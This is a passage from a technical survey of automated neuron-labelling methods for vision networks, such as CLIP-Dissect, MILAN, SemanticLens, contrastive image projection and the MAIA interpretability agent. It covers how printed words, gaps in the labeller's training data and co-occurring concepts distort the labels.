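No published study seems to have measured how often printed words change the labels of neurons. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Liu and colleagues deliberately spoiled their own similarity score. SemanticLens introduced this score to measure how uniform the concept behind a feature is, so the experiment is directly relevant to interpreting neurons.

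Researchers printed words on 2,500 pictures and recalculated the score. When they used 100 different words, many of CLIP's text features each responded most strongly to pictures with the same word. In one late layer of the smallest model, 69% of the text features had a single word on at least half of their ten top-activating images. The more often the word recurred, the more similar CLIP rated the pictures, even if they showed unrelated things.

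This made the score less useful for finding the heads that read text. In the smallest model, the rank correlation between a head's score and its measured effect on accuracy was 0.61 with clean pictures, but 0.17 when the pictures contained words from a set of only five. When Liu and colleagues compared the same top-activating images using DINOv2, which did not learn from text, the correlation was 0.52 with clean pictures and 0.59 with the five words. The top-activating images were still informative, and the error came from using CLIP to compare them. SemanticLens chooses its labels from an average of CLIP vectors, so a repeated word would probably pull that average towards its meaning. Liu and colleagues did not test any labels, however.

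A simple test could measure how the printed words affect the labels. The researcher would record the neurons' activations on the original probe images, then use a text detector to find the words and blur them in a copy that only the labeller receives. In CLIP-Dissect, this changes only the matrix P, and recomputing it once is enough to relabel every neuron.

Blurring the words also changes the picture, so the test needs a control like the one Lin and colleagues used, which blurs areas of the same shapes where there is no text. If blurring the words changed 12% of the labels and blurring the control areas changed 4%, the printed words would account for changes in roughly 8% of the labels.

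Hufe and colleagues have shown that this kind of masking works well enough. They blurred all the text that a detector found, as a comparison for their own method of switching off heads. Blurring raised accuracy on pictures with wrong class names from between 47% and 62% to between 69% and 81%, depending on the model, which was a larger gain than switching off heads gave. It changed accuracy on pictures without added words by at most 0.3 points. They object that a deployed system would have to detect text in every new picture, but this matters little for labelling, because the probe images need this treatment only once.

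Masking the words can change a label without improving it. It would correct "discount" for the sign neuron, but it could also change a correct "text" to "sign" for a neuron that responds to lettering. To decide between the labels, the researcher can run the masked pictures through the target network too. If the neuron stays active, its response does not depend on the words. If its activation drops, the researcher can use scrambled letters to test whether it responds to the look of writing or to particular words.

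Switching off a labeller's reading heads may also remove the information that a picture contains writing at all, because those heads respond to scrambled letters too. Comparing the labels produced with the heads on and off is safer than replacing the first set with the second.

The masking test can also miss an error when the word and the object occur together. In MILAN's training pictures, the word "truck" appears only on pictures of trucks. A neuron that responds to the printed word would have trucks as its top-activating images, and CLIP would label it "truck" with or without the mask. The test pictures are better probe images for this test because their class names are random, so the word "truck" appears on all kinds of objects. Masking the corner would then remove the only thing the neuron's top-activating images have in common.

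## Concepts missing from the labeller's training data

A vision-language model can name what a neuron detects only if its training connected that kind of image with the right words. Otherwise, it may use a more general word, name something similar or find no good match. Gaps in training data are easiest to trace in MILAN, the captioner that helped remove neurons sensitive to printed class names, because its developers collected its training descriptions themselves.

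### How MILAN learned to describe neurons

The 20,000 described neurons come from seven networks. Four of the networks classify pictures, two generate them, and one, DINO, learned from unlabelled pictures. Four of the seven were trained on ImageNet and three on Places365, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and streets.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, spent about 30 seconds per neuron writing one sentence that summarised what the active regions of its 15 images showed. Three workers described each neuron, giving 60,000 descriptions.

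MILAN's captioner uses an image encoder, a ResNet-101 classifier trained on ImageNet, to turn each of the 15 images into a vector based mainly on the highlighted region. A second network uses the 15 vectors to write a description word by word. The encoder stays fixed while the second network learns from the descriptions MILAN is trained on.

MILAN's captioner proposes 50 candidate descriptions, and a separate language model, trained only on the text of the descriptions, estimates how common each candidate is in general. MILAN then chooses among them with the same formula as WPMI in CLIP-Dissect, using the captioner's probability in place of CLIP's, the language model's estimate in place of the average over the layer, and a λ of only 0.2. A description that is 100 times rarer than another gains a factor of 100^0.2, or about 2.5. This can favour "spiders" over "animals" when the captioner gives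 both a reasonable probability, but it can't help if the captioner gives "spiders" a very low probability because few training descriptions mentioned them, or if "spiders" isn't among the 50 candidates.

### MILAN's tests on new networks

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* tests whether MILAN can describe neurons unlike those it was trained on. The tests compare MILAN's descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning using a language model's vectors. Higher scores mean closer agreement.

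| Training neurons | Test neurons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of a network | The rest of the same network | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | Vision transformer | 0.34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
| Classifiers | Image generators | 0.34 |
| Image generators | Classifiers | 0.27 |

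In another test, MILAN trained on all the networks except one, then described the one left out. On the four classifiers, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 and Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25.

These averages suggest that training on the wrong kind of picture does little harm to MILAN's descriptions, but the score is a crude measure. The human annotators agreed with each other only to between 0.17 and 0.27 on the same scale, so MILAN often agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other. A short, general description can achieve this because it overlaps with several more specific ones. MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words and used about 1,000 different words, whereas people's averaged 4.5 words and used about 4,600 different ones.

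MILAN called brass instruments "noodle dishes" and described a neuron for sea life as "similar color patterns". Its developers attribute such mistakes to concepts missing from its training data. The first label is wrong, and the second is so vague that a reader would learn almost nothing about the neuron from it.

### Spiders and buses

Oikarinen and Weng compared versions of MILAN with different training data. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the version trained only on scene networks did worse on concepts such as spiders than the version trained on both scene and ImageNet networks.

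Both versions use the same image encoder, which had learned to recognise spiders because ImageNet includes several classes of them. The scene-only version probably lacked descriptions that connected the encoder's vectors for spiders with the word "spider".

The opposite comparison used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The version trained only on ImageNet networks more often gave labels that were too general, such as "vehicles" for a neuron that responds to buses. ImageNet has several classes of bus, so missing pictures can't explain this label. Perhaps the annotators more often wrote "vehicles" for the ImageNet neurons, many of which may respond to several kinds of vehicle. The label is true, but a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the network groups all vehicles together.

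Modern generative models can have the same kind of gap. They usually connect a vision encoder to a language model through further training on pictures paired with text. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) left a concept out of this paired data. The combined model failed to recognise the concept, although both parts had already learned it.

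They explain why the model can't simply work out the missing connection from related concepts. Suppose that v(x) is the vision encoder's vector for concept x, w(x) is the language model's vector, and a linear map T connects the two. Suppose also that T is correct for horses and stripes, and that v(zebra) = v(horse) + v(stripes). Then

T(v(zebra)) = T(v(horse)) + T(v(stripes)) = w(horse) + w(stripes)

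This gives the right result for zebras only if w(zebra) is also the sum of w(horse) and w(stripes). Gideoni and colleagues prove that a linear map can fit every concept only if all such relations among the vision vectors also hold among the language vectors.

In practice, many relations between concepts hold in language models but not in vision models. The researchers tested 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", using pictures for the vision models and words for the language models. Every language model placed the right answer in its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. Gideoni and colleagues argue that larger models alone won't remove this mismatch. However, many of the analogies involve countries and cities, which are hard to show in a picture, so the mismatch may be smaller for visible things such as spiders.

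### Rare concepts on the web

CLIP learned from far more pictures than MILAN, so few everyday concepts are missing from its training data altogether, but many are rare. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how much this rarity matters. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test collections and counted how often each occurred in various models' training data. A picture counted only if its caption named the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture.

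Across the ten CLIP models tested, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of this count:

accuracy ≈ α + β · log₁₀(number of pictures)

Each tenfold increase in pictures therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, β. If β were 10, going from 100 pictures to 1,000 would add 10 points, and gaining another 10 would take 9,000 more pictures.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on frequent concepts only because the training data contains pictures very similar to the test pictures. They removed the 50 million most similar pictures from a collection of 200 million. Accuracy fell, but it still rose with a concept's frequency. The same was true of models trained entirely on generated pictures and captions, in which the frequencies of concepts differed from those on the web. This makes it less likely that models do worse on concepts that are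 rare on the web only because those concepts are harder to recognise.

More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the collections. Udandarao and colleagues gathered 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, into a test called "Let It Wag!". The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap appeared to be smaller for larger models.

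Replacing one web-trained labeller with another may not help, because the same concepts tend to be rare across web datasets. Concept frequencies in four training datasets correlated at 0.63 to 0.97, even though their makers had gathered and filtered the data differently.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) extended these results to combinations of concepts by testing CLIP on objects that had never appeared together in its training data. The frequency of each individual object in that data predicted how well CLIP handled the combination.

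*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) examined how often concepts appear together, allowing for how common each one is. Its measure is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high when two concepts occur together more often than chance would predict. In generated pictures, CLIP's accuracy rose with the average PMI of the concepts shown, with a correlation of 0.99 and an accuracy gap of 18%. Larger models brought only limited improvement. A neuron for a common object could therefore get a poor label if its top-activating images show the object alongside things it rarely appears with.

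Generative models also do worse on rare categories. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found that the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL on each emotion was related to how often its name occurs in books. Word frequency in books is only an indirect guide to what the models saw in training.

A rare concept can cause two separate problems for CLIP-Dissect. CLIP may give the right word too low a probability, and the word may not be among the 20,000 common English words in the concept set. A better version of CLIP would solve only the first problem, because "wormsnake" couldn't become a label until someone added it to the concept set.

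### Naming herons from pictures of dolphins

A labeller can sometimes name concepts that are missing from the probe images because it learned them in training. Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP-Dissect to label the last layer of ResNet-50 with probe images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct breed for 46 of the 118 dog neurons (39%) and the correct species for 22 of the 59 bird neurons (37%), not far below its 46% accuracy across all 1,000 neurons in the layer. Random guessing from the 1,000 class names would be right about 0.1% of the time.

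Two of the correctly labelled neurons detect the little blue heron and the great white heron. Their top-activating images in CIFAR-100 showed dolphins and dinosaurs, perhaps because of similar colours, water or long necks. CLIP-Dissect could find the right names because CLIP also scored these images as more similar to herons than most other images.

A word that matches a neuron's pictures only weakly can still be chosen, because the correction term compares each word's score with its average over the layer. Suppose the product of probabilities for "killer whale" on a heron neuron's pictures is 40 times as high as the product for "little blue heron". "Killer whale" may also fit the pictures of many other neurons, such as those for whales and sea lions. If its average over the layer is 100 times that of "little blue heron", the corrected score for "little blue heron" is 2.5 times as high as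 the one for "killer whale".

The list of possible answers also contributed, because ImageNet's class names include "killer whale" but not "dolphin", the most obvious description of the pictures. With the 20,000 common words, the labels were further from the true class names. Their average similarity to those names, measured with a sentence encoder, was 0.37 with CIFAR-100 pictures and 0.53 with ImageNet pictures.

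Oikarinen and Weng rightly present the result as a strength of the method. Network Dissection couldn't have found these names, and a captioner such as MILAN is unlikely to mention a heron when given pictures of dolphins. But because the pictures contain no herons, the word "heron" depends on what CLIP has learned about how herons resemble other things. If CLIP had learned little about herons, the same neuron and pictures could have led to another name.

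In this experiment, the class names showed which labels were right, but neurons in the middle of a network have no class names to check against. A person who compared the label "little blue heron" with the dolphins would probably reject it, even though it was correct for that neuron. They would also reject it for a neuron that really did detect dolphins, where the label would be wrong.

A better check is to show the network pictures of the named concept. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) tested labels from CLIP-Dissect this way, measuring what share of pictures activated a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum. For one neuron labelled "bathroom", 93% of bathroom pictures reached that level, compared with 44% of other pictures. For another neuron with the same label, the figures were 2% and 32%, so the label was clearly wrong. Bathrooms are common on the web, so the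 error probably had a cause other than missing training data, but the check works the same way for herons.

### How SemanticLens labels neurons

SemanticLens is designed partly to identify concepts a network lacks. Dreyer and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using Mobile-CLIP, a small, efficient variant of CLIP, as the labeller.

The method first crops a neuron's top-activating images to the parts that contributed to the activation, which removes some of the background that could mislead the labeller. It then averages the vectors of the cropped images to get v(k), which represents neuron k.

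The text encoder produces a vector, t(c), for each concept c on a list chosen by the user. It receives the concept in several phrases, such as "an image of a close up of [concept]". It also receives the phrases with the concept left out, which gives a vector t(0) for the wording alone. The score of concept c for neuron k is

a(c, k) = cos(v(k), t(c)) − cos(v(k), t(0))

SemanticLens labels a neuron with the highest-scoring concept if the score meets a minimum, which Dreyer and colleagues set at 0.025 in one analysis. If a neuron's similarity is 0.24 with its best concept and 0.22 with the empty phrases, the score is 0.02, so the neuron remains unlabelled.

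The empty phrases only help determine whether a neuron's best concept is good enough. They don't change which concept ranks first for that neuron, because the method subtracts the same number from every concept's score.

### The missing cattle breeds

Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to examine how the network recognises the ImageNet class "Ox". They found neurons for water buffalo, ploughing and horns among those that contributed to the class, but none for Angus or Hereford cattle. They suggested that more training pictures might improve the network in such areas.

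This advice is sound only if the network really lacks the breeds. A neuron for Hereford cattle would also go unnoticed in either of these situations:

- **The probe images contain no Herefords.** The neuron's top-activating images would then show other animals or objects.
- **The labeller doesn't connect Herefords with their name.** It might place the pictures closer to "cow" than to "Hereford". Both breed names are also place names, and Angus is a first name and a type of beef, so the words may match quite different pictures.

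All three gaps produce a list of labels without "Hereford". To tell the gaps apart, a researcher could gather photographs of cattle of known breeds, including Hereford and Angus. The table shows what to expect if only one gap is present.

| Test | Gap in the network | Gap in the labeller | Gap in the probe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the labeller match the photographs with the breed names? | Yes | No | Yes |
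| Does a neuron respond selectively to Herefords? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do the probe images include Herefords? | Yes | Yes | No |

In the second test, the researcher runs the photographs through the target network, without using the labeller, and looks for a neuron with higher activations on Herefords than on other cattle. The layer before the output has 2,048 neurons, so one of them may separate a small set of photographs by chance. Choosing the neuron using half of the photographs and testing it on the other half reduces this risk. If no single neuron separates the breeds, a simple classifier trained on the whole layer can show whether several neurons do so together, in which case the network has learned the breed without having a neuron for it.

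SemanticLens can search for neurons with example pictures instead of words, which allows another comparison. If photographs of Herefords lead to a neuron but the word "Hereford" doesn't, the problem is in the link between the pictures and the name. If neither search finds a neuron, the labeller could still be at fault, since both searches use its image encoder.

In this case, the network plausibly doesn't distinguish the two breeds. ImageNet has no class for either, so training on it would have done little to teach the difference. But the probe images also came from ImageNet and may include few of these cattle, so the missing labels alone don't show whether the network can tell the breeds apart.

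### The neurons that SemanticLens left unlabelled

Some neurons that mattered for "Ox" were no closer to any concept on the list than to the empty phrases. Dreyer and colleagues looked at these neurons' pictures and found that the neurons responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. All three often occur in ImageNet's pictures of oxen, which show, for example, farmers ploughing fields with the animals and palm trees in the background.

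The gap here seems to have been in the list of concepts. When Dreyer and colleagues later added descriptions such as "palm tree" and "Indian person", SemanticLens matched them with neurons the network was using. The labeller had therefore learned these concepts, but they were not on the original list because nobody had expected to need them for oxen.

They then tested whether these concepts could mislead the network by generating pictures without oxen and comparing its "Ox" scores on them with its scores on real pictures of oxen. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen ox picture scores higher than a randomly chosen generated one. When the generated pictures contained only one of an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, this probability was above 0.98. When they contained all three, it fell to 0.91, and "Ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of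 them.

Leaving the neurons unlabelled was therefore useful, because it led people to look at them. If SemanticLens had given each neuron the nearest concept on the list, the labels might have seemed to name ordinary parts of a scene with oxen.

An incomplete list can also escape a test of the labels. Dreyer and colleagues checked SemanticLens by generating 40 pictures for each concept and measuring how strongly they activated the neurons. If A(c, k) is the average activation of neuron k on the pictures of concept c, the score of a label is

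(A(label, k) − lowest A) / (highest A − lowest A)

The lowest and highest values are taken over all concepts on the list. With ImageNet's class names as the list, SemanticLens scored 0.75 on neurons in the last block of the ResNet-50, and random labels scored 0.06. But a label gets a perfect score if it is the best one on the list. If the right concept is missing from the list, its pictures aren't in the test either, so its absence doesn't lower the score.

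### When a low score should mean no label

CLIP-Dissect can also leave a neuron unlabelled if the SoftWPMI score of its best concept is below a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, Oikarinen and Weng had two people judge whether labels fitted each neuron's ten top-activating images. A label scored 1 if it fitted most of the images, 0.5 if it fitted about half or was too general, and 0 otherwise. The average for all neurons was 0.655. They set the cutoff at 0.16, the lowest value at which the remaining labels averaged at least 0.75.

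Labels below the cutoff still averaged 0.53, so the cutoff discards many labels that are at least partly right. It also keeps some that are wrong. About 78% of the neurons in ResNet-50 and 70% of those in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes passed the cutoff.

Oikarinen and Weng call neurons that score below the cutoff uninterpretable and conclude that 20% to 30% have no simple explanation. But a neuron can also score low because CLIP has learned little about what it detects. They warn that CLIP-Dissect may not work well for networks that classify astronomical images. If most neurons in such a network fell below the cutoff, the cause could be CLIP's lack of astronomical training rather than the complexity of the neurons. The same applies to medical networks. Dreyer and colleagues labelled one using a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

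Yan and colleagues instead measure uncertainty by running CLIP-Dissect on 100 random resamples of the probe images, counting how often it returns each concept, and applying a threshold of 95 to the counts. This shows how much a label depends on the choice of probe images, but neither resampling nor adding more images can reveal a gap in the labeller's training.

None of these methods reliably catches the error when the labeller substitutes a familiar concept that is close to the right one. A neuron for Hereford cattle would probably match "cow" well, pass the cutoff and keep that label in nearly every resample.

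## Spider or spider web: showing the labeller what does not activate the neuron

A labeller that receives only top-activating images can't distinguish what activates the neuron from whatever else the images have in common. Bouanani and colleagues therefore also give it contrastive images, which resemble the top-activating images but activate the neuron only weakly. Their method, Contrastive Semantic Projection, extends SemanticLens.

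One example is a sparse autoencoder feature from a CLIP model that responds to spider webs. Older methods gave it labels such as "spider" and "garden spider", but images generated from these labels did not activate it strongly. Contrastive Semantic Projection chose "spider web", and generated images of webs did activate it strongly.

Part of the error came from the pictures, because almost all of the feature's top-activating images contain both a spider and a web.

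But the fifth-highest image shows a web without a spider, so "spider web" fits it and "spider" doesn't. That would slightly favour the label "spider web" if the labeller gave spiders and webs equal weight. CLIP, however, gives more weight to whatever a caption would probably name, which in most of these pictures is the spider. SemanticLens averages CLIP's vectors across 30 pictures, so one exception hardly changes the result.

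### FALCON and the words it deletes

The idea of contrastive images comes from FALCON, a method that Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*. FALCON crops a feature's top-activating images to the active region, then uses CLIP to search a large collection of web captions for the five that best match each crop. It scores the words in these captions by how well the captions match the crops.

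One feature responds to Komondors, dogs with a white, corded coat. FALCON's highest-scoring words for it were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). FALCON then extracted words from similar pictures that barely activated the feature and deleted every word that appeared in both lists. This removed "white" and "dog" and left the four more specific words.

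Bouanani and colleagues call this deletion brittle because it does not account for degrees of relevance. Komondors are white, and the feature may respond partly to their colour. In the spider web case, FALCON could delete the correct word if the captions of a few weakly activating pictures mentioned webs.

FALCON also depends on hand-set thresholds. Its developers required more than ten strongly activating images for each feature, and only about 20% of features had that many. They then turned to groups of features that are active together, whose images had more in common. In its tests on a ResNet-18, *CoSy* could apply FALCON only to layers 2 to 4.

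In a study of 115 features, Kalibhat and colleagues asked raters to choose the words that fitted the top-activating images and not the weakly activating ones. Raters preferred FALCON's words 86% of the time and MILAN's 13%. But FALCON selects its words by the same criterion, while MILAN never receives the weakly activating images.

### Finding contrastive images and using them in a prompt

Bouanani and colleagues choose one contrastive image for each top-activating image. They take the image with the most similar CLIP vector from the probe images on which the neuron is less active than its average. For the spider web feature, this produced pictures of arachnids and insects without webs.

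Bouanani and colleagues first used these images to generate candidate labels with six generative InternVL models, from two generations and in sizes of 8, 14 and 38 billion parameters. With the ordinary prompt, the model receives a grid of nine top-activating images and has to name three concepts that all of them share, in at most four words each. With the contrastive prompt, it also receives a grid of the nine paired images and has to name three concepts that all the images in the first grid share and that are missing from the second.

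They labelled 200 sparse autoencoder features this way, which gave 600 labels per model. On average, 390 of these were unique with the ordinary prompt and 529 with the contrastive one. The contrastive prompt also gave slightly longer labels, at 13.1 characters instead of 10.7. For one feature, the top-activating images showed women in various settings and the contrastive images mostly showed men. The ordinary prompt led to labels about human activities, and the contrastive prompt led to labels about women.

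More unique labels are not necessarily more accurate. Bouanani and colleagues tested accuracy with Oikarinen and Weng's measure, the correlation between the activations SigLIP predicts from a label and the real ones. The correlation rose significantly for five of the six models. The 38-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 gained the most, more than 18%, and Bouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit most from the contrast.

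### Subtracting what two pictures share

The second use is to choose among the candidates. Let p be the CLIP vector of a top-activating image and n the vector of its contrastive image, both of length 1. The method replaces p with

v = p − γ · (p · n) · n

The inner product p · n measures how similar the two pictures are, and (p · n) · n is the part of p that points in the same direction as n. The number γ sets how much of this part to remove, from none at γ = 0 to all of it at γ = 1, where only the part of p at right angles to n remains. The method adds up the vectors v of all the pairs, giving more weight to pictures that activate the neuron more strongly. It then chooses the label whose text vector has the highest inner product with the total.

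Suppose CLIP's space had only two dimensions, with "spider" at (1, 0) and "spider web" at (0, 1). A picture of a spider in its web has the vector p = (0.8, 0.6), so "spider" scores higher, at 0.8 to 0.6. The contrastive image, a spider on a leaf, has the vector n = (0.96, 0.28). The inner product p · n is 0.936, so the part of p shared with n is 0.936 · (0.96, 0.28), or about (0.90, 0.26). The table shows the scores after subtracting this part from p.

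| γ | "spider" | "spider web" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.34 |

"Spider web" scores higher than "spider" once γ exceeds about 0.31. Both scores fall as γ increases, since the contrastive picture's vector also points slightly towards webs, but the score for "spider" falls much faster.

Bouanani and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simple model. Suppose that p = α · c + β · f, where c is the concept that activates the neuron, f is something that often appears with it, and α and β are their weights. If the contrastive image contains only f, and f has length 1, the subtraction gives

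v = α · c + (1 − γ) · β · f − γ · α · (c · f) · f

The middle term is the unwanted content, which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The last term is the drawback of the subtraction, which also removes some of the concept itself if c and f point in partly the same direction.

### Results on four sets of neurons

Bouanani and colleagues compared the method with CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens and Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. They labelled 200 neurons each from ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and 200 features from each of two sparse autoencoders trained on a CLIP model. The candidates were the class names of a large version of ImageNet, with or without labels from InternVL3.

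They used three measures, which have weaknesses of their own:

- **Activation** is how strongly pictures generated from the label activate the neuron, as a percentage of its highest activation on the probe images.
- **Separation** is how well the neuron's activation distinguishes these pictures from random photographs, on the same scale as in the comparison of CLIP-Dissect with LINE.
- **Correlation** is the SigLIP measure from the test of candidate labels, as a percentage.

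The table gives averages over the four sets. All columns except the first include labels from the contrastive prompts among the candidates.

| Method | Activation, class names only | Activation | Separation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.5 | 42.5 | 0.88 | 25.1 |
| SemanticLens | 35.7 | 39.6 | 0.85 | 24.8 |
| Linear Explanations | 37.1 | 40.1 | 0.88 | 28.3 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection, γ = 0.5 | 39.5 | 44.1 | 0.89 | 25.8 |
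| Contrastive Semantic Projection, γ = 1 | 40.9 | 45.0 | 0.90 | 25.7 |

The projection leads on activation and, narrowly, on separation, while Linear Explanations clearly leads on correlation. The correlation measure suits Linear Explanations because that method uses similar scores to fit its descriptions to a neuron's whole range of activations. Its labels may also better describe what activates a neuron moderately, while the projection uses only the strongest activations and their counterparts.

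The subtraction accounts for more of the improvement than the contrastive prompts do. With class names only, average activation is 5.2 points higher for the full projection than for SemanticLens. Adding labels that InternVL3 wrote from only the top-activating images raises it by another 3.1 points, and replacing those with labels from the contrastive prompts adds only 1.1 more.

Contrastive prompts made a larger difference for some features. For one feature, the projection selected "animals in snow" when InternVL3 received only top-activating images, and "snow-covered ground" when it also received contrastive ones. The feature's activation on the generated pictures rose from 73% to 93% of its maximum. The better label names only the background, which CLIP-based labellers often miss.

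Bouanani and colleagues also tried a softer version of FALCON's deletion. This version subtracts a label's similarity to the contrastive images from its similarity to the top-activating ones. With class names only, it gave an activation of 29.6% on ResNet-50, barely above SemanticLens at 28.2%, while the full projection reached 34.4%.

### How "elephant" became "elephant tree"

Subtracting too much can turn a correct label into a wrong one. One sparse autoencoder feature responds to elephants, and the older methods labelled it correctly. Its contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat. With γ = 1, the projection produced the label "elephant tree", which is the name of a plant, while with γ = 0.5 it produced "African elephant".

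A small calculation shows how this can happen. The first number of each vector represents what elephants share with other animals, and the second represents what is peculiar to elephants. The picture and the word "elephant" both have the vector (0.8, 0.6). "Elephant tree" has (0, 0.7) because it contains the word "elephant", and the rest of its length lies in a plant direction, in which the picture has no component. The contrastive image shows another animal and has the vector (1, 0).

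Before subtraction, "elephant" scores 1.0 and "elephant tree" scores 0.42. Full subtraction leaves (0, 0.6), which lowers "elephant" to 0.36 while "elephant tree" stays at 0.42. The correct word is penalised because an elephant is an animal, and full subtraction removes everything animal from the picture. Half subtraction leaves (0.4, 0.6), and "elephant" scores 0.68, again higher than "elephant tree" at 0.42.

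Weaker subtraction helps only in some cases. On ResNet-50, activation rose steadily with γ and was highest at γ = 1. On the sparse autoencoder that contains the elephant feature, it peaked at γ = 0.9. On skin lesions, where the paired images were very similar, full subtraction did worse than half subtraction. A user would need to know which neurons require a lower value, and Bouanani and colleagues have no principled way to choose it.

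### Differences that CLIP does not register

A CLIP model also chooses the contrastive images. Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that both this search and the projection inherit the model's blind spots.

The search can still succeed when CLIP's vectors barely encode what the neuron detects, because the target network determines which images count as weakly activating. Suppose a neuron responds to rough plaster but not to smooth plaster, and CLIP gives both almost the same vector. The search may well pair a rough wall with a smooth one, and InternVL might detect the difference. But the projection uses only CLIP's vectors, so the subtraction would leave mostly incidental differences, such as a lamp or a window. These differences partly cancel over many pairs, but the method can't recover a texture that CLIP's vectors don't encode.

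Some concepts are also hard to separate with real pictures. For a stripe detector whose top-activating image shows a zebra, the most similar weakly activating picture may be a horse. Subtracting the horse leaves what distinguishes a zebra from a horse, which fits both "stripes" and "zebra". Unlike spiders without webs, zebras without stripes are hard to find. Bouanani and colleagues tested only late layers, so it is unknown whether their method would correct CLIP-Dissect's mistakes on early layers.

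FALCON chooses its weakly activating images without CLIP. It selects images on which the feature being described has a low activation, but the target network's other features behave much as they do on the top-activating images. This keeps CLIP's blind spots from affecting the selection, though FALCON still gets the words for its descriptions from CLIP.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) showed the labeller the images with the lowest activations. GPT-5.6-Terra described each of 200 sparse autoencoder features of DINOv3, a vision transformer, in one sentence. It then used each description to predict which of two similar bird photographs would activate the feature more, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was right 62.9% of the time when it had written the description from top-activating images alone, and 67.3% when it had also received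 the low-activating ones.

Gu and colleagues argue that low-activating images can't directly separate properties that occur together. For one feature, it was unclear from the high- and low-activating images whether it concerned pale tail feathers, the pose of the tail or birds in flight. To separate such properties, they raise or lower the feature inside the network and use a decoder to turn the result back into a picture. Raising this feature made the tail whiter.

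Adding these reconstructions to the other two sets raised GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9% when it made its predictions directly from the example pictures. Accuracy stayed at about 67% when it relied on a written description, possibly because one sentence is too short to hold the extra detail.

### Agents that edit pictures

An agent can try to make a picture of a spider without a web instead of having to find one. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, a generative vision-language model, tools for making and testing such pictures. Their agent, MAIA, often starts with a neuron's 15 top-activating images and proposes several hypotheses. It then writes short programs that generate or edit pictures, measures the neuron's activation on them and revises its hypotheses. In one experiment, it added antelope horns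 to a picture of a horse.

The best evidence that counterexamples reduce errors caused by things that often appear together comes from a network that classifies four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed usually appeared against its own type of background. MAIA examined 50 neurons and kept the 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed whatever the background. A classifier using only these neurons was 83.7% accurate on pictures with different pairings of breed and background, compared with 73.1% for the original network.

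GPT-4V also labelled the neurons from their top-activating images alone, without experiments. The researchers kept the 23 neurons whose labels were about dogs, and the resulting classifier was only 69.0% accurate. Some of these neurons probably responded to backgrounds. But the comparison somewhat favours MAIA, because it was instructed to look for neurons that depended on something other than the breed.

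MAIA's advantage is less clear in describing neurons. For 100 neurons of ResNet-152, pictures that fitted MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 3.50, compared with 3.37 for CLIP-Dissect and 2.99 for MILAN. But unrelated pictures produced 1.33 for MAIA and 1.14 for CLIP-Dissect, so CLIP-Dissect's labels separated fitting pictures from unrelated ones slightly better. In layer1, MAIA's labels produced lower activations than those of either older method.

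Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA's tools often limited its experiments. The editing model sometimes failed to remove an object, removed the wrong one or changed too much of the picture. The image generator had trouble with requests such as a flagpole without a flag, which is similar to a web without a spider. The researchers told MAIA to replace things instead of removing them, but some failures remained. With a better generator, DALL-E 3, the average activation for a subset of the ResNet-152 neurons rose from 3.56 to 4.64. Current image models probably make fewer such mistakes.

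MAIA also showed confirmation bias. It sometimes stopped experimenting and described a single generated picture that had activated the neuron more than the real images had. In one case, an underwater scene led to a label that was too specific. This may be partly because MAIA was instructed to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than before. But a low activation for a picture of a spider without a web would be evidence against the label "spider".

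Later agents have more freedom to experiment. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor to MAIA that builds on its tools, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and can reuse results from earlier experiments in new code. Stammer and colleagues let their version of MAIA run for 25 rounds before it has to give a label. Contrastive images could give such agents real counterexamples from the start, but Bouanani and colleagues tested them only with single prompts.

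## Skin lesions and mammograms: general and specialist labellers

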